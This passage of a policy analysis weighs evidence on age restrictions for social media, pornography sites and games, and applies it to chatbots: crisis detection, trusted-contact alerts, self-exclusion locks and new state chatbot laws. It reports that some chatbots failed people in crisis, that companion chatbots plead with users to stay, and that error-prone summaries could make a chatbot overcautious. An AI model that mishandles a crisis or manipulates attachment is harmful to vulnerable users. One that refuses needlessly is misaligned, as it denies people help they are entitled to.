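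Most of the children didn't need a workaround. Among those who still had an account, half told eSafety that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, only 2% to 3% of under-16s had used a VPN or a similar tool. The Australian results therefore mainly reflect platforms that did little checking, and can't show how well the rule would work if they applied it properly.

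The government also blames the companies. In June 2026 it announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety, the regulator, demand evidence of what platforms had done, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). eSafety had named five platforms over compliance concerns in March. By July it had seen some improvement but was still concerned about all five, FBC News reports.

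### A test at the 16th birthday

Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be alike in almost every other way, so the law would probably be the cause of any sudden jump in social media use at the 16th birthday.

The study found no clear jump in daily use at age 16, but it was far too small to prove that the ban failed, though many people have read it that way. The main test of daily use included only the 87 participants who were close enough to 16. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. That range includes nearly every possible result, from a ban that worked almost perfectly to one that backfired badly.

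The simpler figures from the same study look better for the law. Daily use fell by 9 points among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose by 9 points among those aged 16 and over. But the older group included only 100 teenagers, and most families in the study came from one state, New South Wales.

The design could also miss a real effect. If a 15-year-old leaves Instagram, her 16-year-old friend has less reason to use it, so the law could reduce use in both age groups without creating a gap between them.

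### Why some teenagers went back

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that an age rule for social media needs enough children to follow it at the same time. Banned teenagers said, on average, that about two-thirds of their peers would have to stop before they would. The researchers calculated that only 27% had stopped, by comparing weekly use among 14- and 15-year-olds with use among older teenagers who could still have accounts:

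1 − (63.8% ÷ 87.1%) ≈ 27%

They predicted that this share would shrink, and their next survey suggests that it did. Max Planck Society's *Social media* (2026) reports that in June, 92% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week, up from 64% in April, and only 6% were following the rule. Half of the teenagers in the June survey said they had left at least one platform but returned when they saw that most others were still using it. In addition, 45% said that teenagers who followed the rule by leaving were less popular, while only 4% said they were more popular.

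The size of the rise is suspicious. If the researchers calculated the 6% in the same way as before, then about 98% of older teenagers must have been using these platforms in June, up from 87% in April. The rule doesn't apply to older teenagers, so something else must have changed, perhaps the mix of people who answered. The researchers reply that compliance also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers who took part in both surveys. That supports a real decline, but 93 is a small sample for judging its size.

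Bursztyn also runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth holds shares in it. The paper discloses this and says the company had no role in the research. These interests are relevant because the paper recommends pairing bans with other measures that change teenagers' habits.

### Pornography laws in US states

The best data is on identity-linked checks, because many US states introduced them at different times. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, usually with a government ID or a similar method. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

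In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google search data to estimate the effects of state age-verification laws. They compared each state that had a law with a combination of states that didn't, built to match its search pattern before the law. Any later difference was the law's estimated effect. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%. Searches for a large site that didn't comply were up 48%, and searches for VPNs were up 24%.

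A search isn't a visit, and these percentages can't be added together because each one starts from a different number of searches. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems. They used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans whose devices carried tracking software. The software recorded visits made through a VPN too, and the researchers knew which state each person lived in. They compared viewing time in states where Pornhub had just shut down with time in states where it hadn't. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites:

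| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Stayed on sites that never restricted access |
| 30 | Continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs |
| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones |
| 10 | Stopped |

The researchers inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that had blocked their state, because they couldn't observe it directly. Some of those 30 hours may have come from adults who legally proved their age on another site, but the researchers expect this share to be small.

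This study has serious limits as evidence about children, because all the panel members were adults. The 10 hours that stopped are partly a drawback of the laws, since these people were entitled to watch. The evidence on minors is indirect and conflicting. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children, which might mean that some children had stopped.

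The second limit is that Pornhub closed its site to everyone instead of checking ages. The results therefore show what people do when a popular site disappears, and they might behave differently if they could get in by showing an ID. The records also leave out private browsing and come mostly from desktop computers, but most people watch pornography on phones.

Phoenix Center (2025), which ran its own analysis of Google searches, argues that the laws may restrict adults' rights more than children's access, because minors are especially good at using VPNs. That could be true, but Google's search data can't show it because they don't separate minors from adults.

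### Britain's checks since July 2025

Barnes and colleagues contrast Australia's ban with the British rules, which appear to have had a larger effect. They cite falls of 30% to 50% in access to pornography sites after the British checks began. Subscriptions at some VPN companies rose by more than 1,000%.

Part of the measured fall in British traffic is probably due to VPN use, because a site counts someone in Leeds who connects through a VPN server in Amsterdam as a Dutch visitor. Ofcom estimated that the number of people using VPN apps each day rose from about 650,000 before the checks began to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November. That decline reversed two-thirds of the increase, though some people may have switched to browsers with a built-in VPN, which a count of apps could miss.

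Other visitors went to sites without checks. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* quotes an executive at Pornhub's owner, Aylo, who said traffic to some sites that ignored the rules had "grown exponentially". Aylo has an interest in saying so because it loses visitors to those sites, but Tech Policy Press also reports large increases at non-compliant sites in the first month. Nobody appears to have tracked individual British users as Brown and colleagues did in the United States, so it's unclear how many people stopped watching altogether.

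Another reason British children may benefit more than American ones is that the British rules cover any service that allows pornography, while the American laws generally leave out social media. In a survey of British 16- and 17-year-olds from before the rules, 63% had seen pornography on social media, compared with 47% on pornography sites, according to City, University of London's *Four in five UK 16- and 17-year-olds have seen online pornography* (2021). But 46% of those teenagers had already used a VPN or Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, so many older teenagers had a way to avoid the checks years before they began.

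### Gaming limits in China and South Korea

Chinese game companies have to register players under their real names, which lets them limit minors' playing time. In November 2019, the government set the limit at 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the limit's effect with records of more than 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion Chinese gaming accounts. They found no sign that heavy gaming had become less common. Accounts were 14% more likely to be played heavily in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to be meaningful.

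The records didn't include players' ages, so a drop among minors could have been hidden by data from a much larger number of adults. The study also covers only one part of the industry and predates the far stricter limit of 2021, which allows minors one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Still, it shows that even a strong identity system backed by a powerful government doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour.

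From 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Like the country's real-name rule for websites, the ban relied on national registration numbers. Choi and colleagues (2018) used yearly national surveys of teenagers and found no lasting reduction in internet use large enough to matter in practice. Teenagers could log in with a parent's number, and the ban largely left out mobile games, which became much more popular in those years.

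### Did children come to less harm?

Almost all of these studies measure access, such as who has an account, what people search for or how long they play. They assume that less access means less harm. Brown and colleagues say they have no findings on whether people were better off for watching less pornography.

Australia has the most direct evidence so far. Most children told eSafety that their wellbeing had changed little or not at all after three months, and 65% thought the rule had not affected them. Some of the rest felt less connected to their friends, and others felt safer or under less pressure to be online.

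Too few children left social media for this result to rule out a benefit from leaving. The share of children with an account fell by about 10 percentage points. If leaving raised a child's wellbeing by one point on a ten-point scale, the average for all children would rise by only 0.1 points, which a survey of 1,000 families could easily miss.

A clearer side effect was that the share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23% to 33%. Some children may have stopped telling their parents, or some parents may have assumed the ban had worked. Either would be worrying with a chatbot, because parents who believe their child no longer uses one won't ask about the conversations.

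eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* plans to track mental health, exposure to online harms and whether children seek help, over two years. The last survey is due in late 2027. An editorial published with the study by Barnes and colleagues asks for more than this. According to BMJ Group (2026), it wants researchers to examine how well companies apply the rules, where users go instead, and outcomes other than mental health.

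### How many alternatives are there?

The American pornography laws had a small effect largely because half of all viewing took place on sites that ignored them. The result can be written as a product:

total reduction = share of use on services that obey × share of that use that stops

For the top pornography sites, the reduction was 50% × 20% = 10%. If services with 90% of the use had complied with the rules and people had reacted in the same way, the reduction would have been 18%. It might well have been larger, since people would have had fewer alternatives.

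General-purpose chatbots look more promising on this count. Most come from a few large companies that have offices, customers and reputations in the countries that regulate them. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub obeyed the laws partly because it was so prominent. Companion chatbots are harder to regulate because there are many small apps that a regulator may never have heard of. Tech Policy Press warns that restrictions could push children towards providers in other countries or models they run themselves.

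That warning may overstate how far ordinary users will look. Almost all the viewing that moved between pornography sites went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the most popular. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites. If chatbot users behave similarly, compliance by all the best-known companies would matter most, and one large company that refused could do more damage than hundreds of small apps. But someone attached to a particular AI companion may search harder than someone looking for a free video, as the teenagers who left Character.AI did.

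VPNs should be less of a problem for chatbots if the large providers protect teenagers in every country. Brown and colleagues add that an age signal from the device could make VPNs less useful for avoiding checks, because the site would receive it wherever the user appeared to be. The signal wouldn't stop anyone from moving to a site that ignored it.

### Friends and homework

Teenagers in Australia stayed on social media mainly because their friends were there. A 14-year-old who stops using a chatbot doesn't miss a party invitation or a group chat, so she can follow a rule even if nobody else in her class does. A restriction might therefore last longer for chatbots than for social media, although it is also easier to switch to another chatbot.

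Australian teenagers don't seem to have replaced social media with AI companions. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of participants, depending on age group, said they spent less time with AI companions after the social media ban began, and 8% to 12% said they spent more. Messaging apps gained far more. These figures are self-reported, and few participants had left social media, so a stricter ban could have a different effect.

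Chatbots are also more useful to minors than most of the services in these studies, because they can help with homework. Some parents helped their children get round Facebook's age limit because they thought the service was worth having, and a ban on chatbots would give many parents a reason to do the same. Safer defaults should give them less reason to help a child avoid the controls.

However, none of these studies tests that idea, because they evaluate filters, account bans, blocked sites and time limits, all of which restrict access. There seems to be no population-level study of a service that stayed open to minors but treated them differently, as OpenAI now does with ChatGPT. This evidence is therefore a better guide to the effects of banning chatbots for minors than to those of offering versions designed for teenagers.

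### Did the rules fail, or did they stop casual users?

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and bans haven't worked for social media. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and criticizes many of them for copying these measures. Ambrose recommends parental controls and an optional "child flag" that parents would set on a device and that apps and websites would have to check for.

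The Australian surveys and the American browsing data support this view, but there is even less evidence for the alternatives. The home filter is the best-studied control that parents can switch on, and it made no measurable difference in Britain. A child flag might do better because the service itself would act on it, but nobody has tested one on a large scale.

The more favourable reading is that the rules stopped people who weren't trying very hard to get access. British traffic fell sharply, and about one in ten Australian children no longer had an account. The share of Australian children who said most kids their age use social media also fell, from 85% to 74%, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed. The change in parents' attitudes was clearest among those with children aged 10 to 12, many of whom would not have had an account yet. If these children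 join later than their older siblings did, the rule could achieve more in five years than it did in three months. The June survey of 14- and 15-year-olds gives reason to doubt this will happen without better enforcement.

The American figure of 10% doesn't settle the argument, because it measures hours rather than people, and a law could stop many casual visitors while barely changing total hours. Among devices that visited pornography sites, the lightest third averaged 0.13 minutes a week and the heaviest third 36.8 minutes. If everyone in the lightest third had stopped and nobody else had changed, total viewing time would have fallen by less than half of 1%.

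For chatbots, the right measure depends on the harm. If the concern is a 12-year-old's first exposure to sexual role-play, researchers should count how many children reach it. Emotional dependence builds up over long use, so there they should track the hours of the heaviest users, whose use the earlier rules seem to have changed least.

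## How can adults at risk be protected when age says nothing about risk?

A passport can show that a man is 45, but not whether he is suicidal, losing touch with reality, dependent on a chatbot or in the early stages of dementia. Any of these conditions can begin after he opens an account, and some come and go within weeks. Parents can also impose controls on a child, whereas adults generally have the right to refuse them.

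Adults set up their own phones and can undo any restriction on them, so device-side controls mainly protect those who choose them. An identity check can't show who is at risk, but it can help enforce a restriction that someone has requested. Only the provider can look for signs of distress in what people write.

Sometimes nobody outside the chat has the chance to notice that an adult is at risk. NPR (2026) describes the case of Sophie, who died by suicide after moving in with her parents. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. Months later, the friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found that she had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

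### What the detectors look for

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that scans active conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot for adults. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts or a fictional scene about suicide or self-harm, a banner appears with ways to call a helpline or chat with a trained professional. Because the classifier also flags fiction, novelists will sometimes see the banner unnecessarily, but a person in crisis may describe their own feelings through a character.

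OpenAI uses detailed guides to the signs of psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The guides don't cover cognitive decline. When ChatGPT detects acute distress, it may pass the conversation to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose its reasoning models for this because they apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

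Some warning signs are visible only over time. A question about a medicine may look harmless unless the user wrote the night before that he wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT overcautious with someone who was never at risk.

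Other people can report concerns too. Anthropic has a procedure for concerns from users or outside parties, in which it considers how specific and imminent the suicide risk is.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show each kind of sign. The last column applies those shares to a billion weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size in September 2026:

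| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Out of a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates count people who wrote something worrying, whether or not those people are in danger. This count can include someone who joked about suicide and miss someone who is planning it but hasn't told the chatbot.

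### When one flag in eight is right

As with planned attacks, crises are so rare that even a good detector can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at acute risk, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk, but also flags 9,985 others:

share of flags that are right = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

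The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | People wrongly flagged, per million users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 93% |

OpenAI hasn't published its detector's error rates. It acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. The false-positive rate may well be far below 1%. If OpenAI got its 0.15% figure by counting the users its system flagged, the system can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.15% of users, but some of the users in that figure were false positives.

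Small weekly rates also add up. If a user had a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, independent of other weeks, they would have a 41% chance of at least one in a year. In practice, false alarms would cluster among certain users, so a crime writer or a nurse might get one every week while most people never get any.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag:

| Response | What it costs someone wrongly flagged | Reasonable if only 12% of flags are right? |
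|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | A moment's annoyance | Yes |
| More careful replies | A less direct answer | Usually, if the caution is brief and the user still gets help |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | Only with the user's consent or stronger evidence |
| Alert to a relative or friend | An upsetting and untrue message about suicide | Only after someone has reviewed the conversation |
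| Suspended account | Loss of a service the user may rely on | No |

Calling the police would need stronger evidence still.

Human reviewers can also read only a limited number of flagged conversations. At the error rates in this example, a billion users would produce about 11.3 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take around 23,600 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so they can see only a small fraction of the flags. The company can raise the threshold for review, which means missing more people in danger, or limit review to users who have asked for it.

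### Telling someone the user trusts

OpenAI launched a feature of this kind for adults in May 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then look at what the user wrote. OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message.

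The message to the trusted contact gives only the general reason and a request to check in. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the contact sees no transcript, and that no conversation goes to the reviewers unless the user has received the warning first. The warning respects the user's choice, but it also gives someone who has changed his mind about the arrangement time to remove the contact or stop writing. The contact also gives up some privacy, because the user gives OpenAI the contact's name and email address before the contact has agreed to anything.

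Few people may know the feature exists. A producer who opened a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found no mention of it during set-up. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice mode and that adoption had been good, but gave no number.

Enrolment probably limits the benefit of alerting contacts more than the detector does. Suppose 10% of people at risk have named a contact, the system detects 90% of their crises and reviewers confirm 80% of those. Alerts would then reach the contacts of about 7% of people at risk. A perfect detector would raise this only to 8%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 14%.

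The people who most need a contact may be the least willing to name one. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. She doubted that a chatbot could get them past this, though she saw the feature as another opportunity for human support. Ursula Whiteside, who leads a suicide prevention charity, was more hopeful. People in her organisation's focus groups, many of whom had survived suicide attempts, wanted something they could set up in advance while thinking clearly. Sophie had told nobody close to her, so it's hard to know whether she would have used the feature.

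OpenAI stops sending alerts to parents with linked accounts when their teenager turns 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the company notifies both parent and teenager about a week ahead, then unlinks the accounts. A girl whose parents received an alert in March could turn 18 in April in the same state of mind, and her parents would receive no further alerts. She can accept a new link to her parents or name a trusted contact, but only if she chooses to.

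### How well do chatbots handle a crisis?

Both companies report large improvements in how their models reply. Anthropic tested models from late 2025 on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and compared them with the older Claude Opus 4.1. The figures show how often each model responded appropriately:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
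| A longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation that an older model may already have handled badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The single-message test is the easiest and the least like Sophie's months of conversation. Opus 4.1 scored 97% on it but failed in nearly half of the longer conversations, so a company that published only the single-message result would give a misleading picture.

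OpenAI's October 2025 update raised GPT-5's score from 77% to 91% on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI estimates that in real use, replies about suicide that fell short of its standards became 65% less common. It doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

These scores measure how closely a model follows the company's own rules, and experts don't always agree on what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The scores also don't show how often the detector misses someone or raises a false alarm. The closest figure is Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests, but the classifier can still flag a harmless request that the model answers.

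Independent tests have produced less favorable results. Common Sense Media found that Claude offers crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone to outside help. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT often left out a crisis hotline. Both assessments were about teenagers. Adults may describe distress differently, and they get fewer default protections.

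### Blocks and registers for gamblers

Gambling is the closest precedent, because Britain has controls in all three places. The *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) from GamCare, the charity that runs the national gambling helpline, describes two of them. Gamban software blocks gambling sites and apps on a person's devices for six months to five years. Gamstop is a national register through which people exclude themselves from all licensed gambling sites for six months, one year or five years. Gamban's *Impact Report* explains that Gamstop works because operators can match their customers against the identity details people registered. The third control is operators' duty to monitor customers for signs of harm, such as sharply rising losses.

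Most people who join the register say it helps. In a 2024 Ipsos evaluation, 75% of users said they had stopped gambling online and almost half said they had stopped altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). 80% would recommend it to someone they know (Gamstop, 2024). People who had gone back to gambling may have been less likely to answer, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many would have stopped anyway. Users also said the register didn't remove the urge to gamble, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme*.

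Some act on that urge at unlicensed sites, which the scheme doesn't cover. In the same evaluation, 8% of more than 4,600 users said they had done so, according to a Gamstop newsletter for operators. Many of these sites use the label "non-Gamstop casinos", according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). The register has created a group of people who want to gamble but can't do so legally, and some companies now advertise to them.

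Results from Sweden, which has had a similar register since 2019, look much worse. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) surveyed 997 online gamblers. About 7% had excluded themselves, and 38% of those had gambled anyway. That is about 27 people out of 70, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 49%. In *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden*, 61% of self-excluded people reported gambling at a follow-up.

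Part of the gap arises because the surveys measured different things. The 8% covers only unlicensed sites, whereas the Swedish studies covered gambling in general. An earlier British survey also covered gambling in general, and 471 of its 1,703 Gamstop users (28%) still gambled in some form, 300 of them in person, according to Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion*. The 28% is much closer to the Swedish 38%.

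Self-exclusion seems to work less well for people with other psychiatric conditions. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* examined the records of patients at a Swedish treatment unit. Those who had gambled despite excluding themselves were more likely to have another psychiatric condition than those who had stayed away. The study can't show that the condition caused the relapse. But the result is discouraging for self-exclusion from chatbots, where a psychiatric condition may be the reason someone needs protection.

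Many people at risk never sign up for self-exclusion schemes. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, surveyed 1,007 online gamblers and found that 9% had at some point joined Gamstop, which lets people block themselves from licensed gambling sites. Among those whose answers indicated problem gambling, the share was 38%, which is high for a voluntary scheme but still leaves out most of the people the scheme is meant for.

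Combining controls may help. In an evaluation of a partnership that offers GamCare's helpline, Gamban and Gamstop together, 68% of GamCare's participants said that using more than one made it much easier to gamble less. But this figure comes from a single online session with 55 people, recruited through a survey of Gamban users who had joined the scheme. Even in this group, participants described getting round the controls by using offshore sites and cryptocurrency or uninstalling the software.

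None of these studies tests the gambling operators' own monitoring, which is the closest equivalent to a chatbot company's distress detection. The gambling research therefore provides fairly good evidence about restrictions that people choose for themselves, but very little about finding people who haven't asked for help.

### Could a user lock his own settings?

Suppose the 14-year-old has a 19-year-old friend who notices that he himself stays up until three every morning talking to a chatbot that acts as his romantic companion. He wants to keep the chatbot because he also uses it for his college work. One afternoon, he decides to turn off romantic conversation and block all use after midnight for the next six months.

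ChatGPT doesn't offer adults a lock like this. They can turn on extra filtering, but OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that they can turn it off again in the same menu, so the friend could undo his decision in seconds at one in the morning.

Most British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards. Gamstop explains that a customer who removes the block usually has to wait 48 or 72 hours before payments go through again. The customer stays in control, but can't act on a sudden impulse. A chatbot company could add the same delay to its settings. The delay would affect only people who chose it, and the company wouldn't need to know why they had.

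The lock should have an exception for emergencies. If the friend became suicidal at two in the morning, shutting him out completely could remove the only place where he was willing to talk. The chatbot could still respond to a crisis and show him a helpline while refusing to resume the romance.

A lock with one company doesn't stop someone from using another company's product, a problem gambling regulators know well. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* explains that people who excluded themselves from one operator could gamble with another, which led to schemes covering many operators. The friend could similarly download a different companion app, or open a second account with another email address.

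Software on his phone would block many companion apps without sharing information about him with any of the companies. This would suit apps that offer only companionship, but not the general-purpose chatbot he needs for college.

### What a register would cost

A national register for chatbots would close more gaps, but people would lose much more privacy. Licensed gambling sites already have to establish who their customers are, whereas someone can use a chatbot with just an email address, and sometimes without an account. To enforce a register the size of Gamstop's, which had 614,738 people on it in 2026, providers would have to check the identity of every chatbot user in the country, because an excluded person could otherwise open a new account under another name.

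The list would be sensitive. Gamstop passes people's details to operators so that the operators can block them (Payment Expert, 2023). With a chatbot register, dozens of companies would learn that a named person believes he can't control his use of AI, or fears what it does to his mental health. Such records can also outlast the problem. Once a person's minimum exclusion ends, Gamstop keeps their data for seven years of inactivity before archiving it. Under the same rule, if the friend excluded himself for six months at 19, his details would stay in active use until he was about 27.

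More than a quarter of Gamstop's users still gambled, even though the country licenses its gambling operators. A larger share would probably get around the chatbot register, because it wouldn't cover open-weight models or many foreign companion apps. The lock with a delay would offer much of the same help to people who want it, without identifying anyone.

### Adults who don't choose protection

A lock helps people who recognise their problem, but someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever, and a woman with dementia may not remember asking the same question an hour ago. Her daughter might want to switch on protections for her. British banks get the same request for gambling blocks, and Gamstop says they allow it only if the relative holds power of attorney, the legal authority to act for someone else. OpenAI lets a parent invite an adult child to link accounts again, but the adult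 has to accept. Both rules prevent a controlling relative or partner from imposing restrictions under the pretext of concern. They also mean help may come only after a family goes through a legal process, unless the person agreed to the help while she was well.

The other option is to give every adult a little protection, without working out who is at risk. For example, companion chatbots could be barred from pleading with any user to stay when they want to leave. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* finds that US state laws on companion chatbots often require companies to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, but typically place few other limits on chatbot design except for minors.

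Rules for everyone also have a downside. *Sam Altman announces ChatGPT will soon allow erotic chats for verified adults*, published by afaqs!, reports that OpenAI's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's caution over mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Altman wanted to treat adults like adults and, according to The Independent, said that users who want ChatGPT to act like a friend should get that. For most people this is a harmless preference, and overriding it would be hard to justify. But by OpenAI's estimate, about one user in 670 shows signs of heightened attachment in a given week, and these users may be among the keenest to have a chatbot that acts like a friend.

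## Who is responsible when the protection fails?

In the United States, responsibility increasingly varies by state. California makes a chatbot company act on the age that a phone sends it, but excuses some honest mistakes. New York requires the company to check ages itself. Texas requires the app store to check ages and get a parent's consent. The new California and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has applied them yet, but their texts show that who is responsible depends on where the control sits.

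### What a company counts as knowing

Under the federal law COPPA, a company can usually say it didn't know that a child had lied about her age. California's Digital Age Assurance Act removes that excuse when a phone sends the user's age bracket. If the 14-year-old's phone sends "13 to 15", the Act treats the chatbot company as having "actual knowledge" of her age range, even if the company ignores the signal.

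The Act has no rules about what a 14-year-old may see. The company has to use the signal to comply with other laws, so the signal matters most where another law protects minors. A company that makes a calculator app probably has nothing to change when the signal shows that a user is 14.

The California Legislature's *AB-1043 Age verification signals* (2025) treated a developer that received a user's age signal as knowing that user's age range on every platform and point of access of the app. The amended version that GovBuddy reproduces ties this knowledge to places where the user can create an account or log in. California relies on a second law for chatbots in a browser.

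### Find out, or protect everyone

The governor signed the second law, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that offers a companion chatbot must either establish every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by how the company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

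A company that chooses to establish ages starts with the age signal from the user's phone. If there is no signal, the company must have "reasonably determined" that the user isn't a minor, a standard that comes from California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general's draft rules for that standard accept face scans, government IDs and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of their age.

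Oddly, this means the chatbot company can generally rely on a false birthdate that makes the girl 19 if she enters it when setting up her own phone, but not if she types it into the chatbot's website on a school laptop.

A company can avoid the age check by protecting every user, but the protections are strict. By default, it must turn off push notifications and most memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest or encouraging users to rely on it for emotional support. A company that offers a homework tutor could apply these rules to all its users, but one that sells romantic companions couldn't.

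Banning children may be the cheapest way to comply. A company that identifies minors and shuts them out must still check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. A law meant to make chatbots safer for children could therefore encourage companies to exclude children, as Character.AI had already done.

Companies already offering a companion chatbot have until 1 January 2029 to complete their first audit, and then need another every two years. An outside auditor checks whether the company follows its own policies and the law. The attorney general receives a summary and the public gets a shorter one. The full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it.

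Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companies that offer only companion chatbots.

### New York's duty to check

New York's law makes ignorance of a user's age a weaker excuse. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and sexually explicit replies. A company may provide these to a user in New York only if it has used an approved method to determine that she isn't a minor and doesn't know otherwise. A company that provides them without checking breaks the law even if it doesn't know the user's age.

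The company can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't need a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare, because the governor signed the bill on 28 October and it takes effect on 1 January.

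New York may not accept the phone signal that California relies on. An "18 or over" bracket based on a birthdate that the phone's owner typed in looks like self-declaration, which can't unlock the adult version. The attorney general can settle this in regulations.

The two states also differ on memory. New York's list of unsafe features includes using information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session. Taken literally, this would stop ChatGPT from using its safety summaries, which carry warning signs about suicide from one conversation to the next. California's restriction exempts information needed to keep a child safe. This difference is a good example of Ambrose's warning that a patchwork of state laws will complicate compliance without protecting children well.

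The New York law also covers far more than companion apps, applying to generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council of New York State as saying the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. That seems exaggerated, since a company can still offer minors a chatbot without the listed features. But those features include replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, which may be hard to avoid in a general-purpose chatbot.

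### When the signals disagree

A chatbot company will often have more than one piece of evidence about a user's age. In California, "clear and convincing" information of the company's own overrides the phone's signal, and the law then treats the company as knowing the age that this information shows. For the 14-year-old, this could work out as follows:

| Signal from the phone | Other evidence | Likely result in California |
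|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | None | The company must treat her as a minor |
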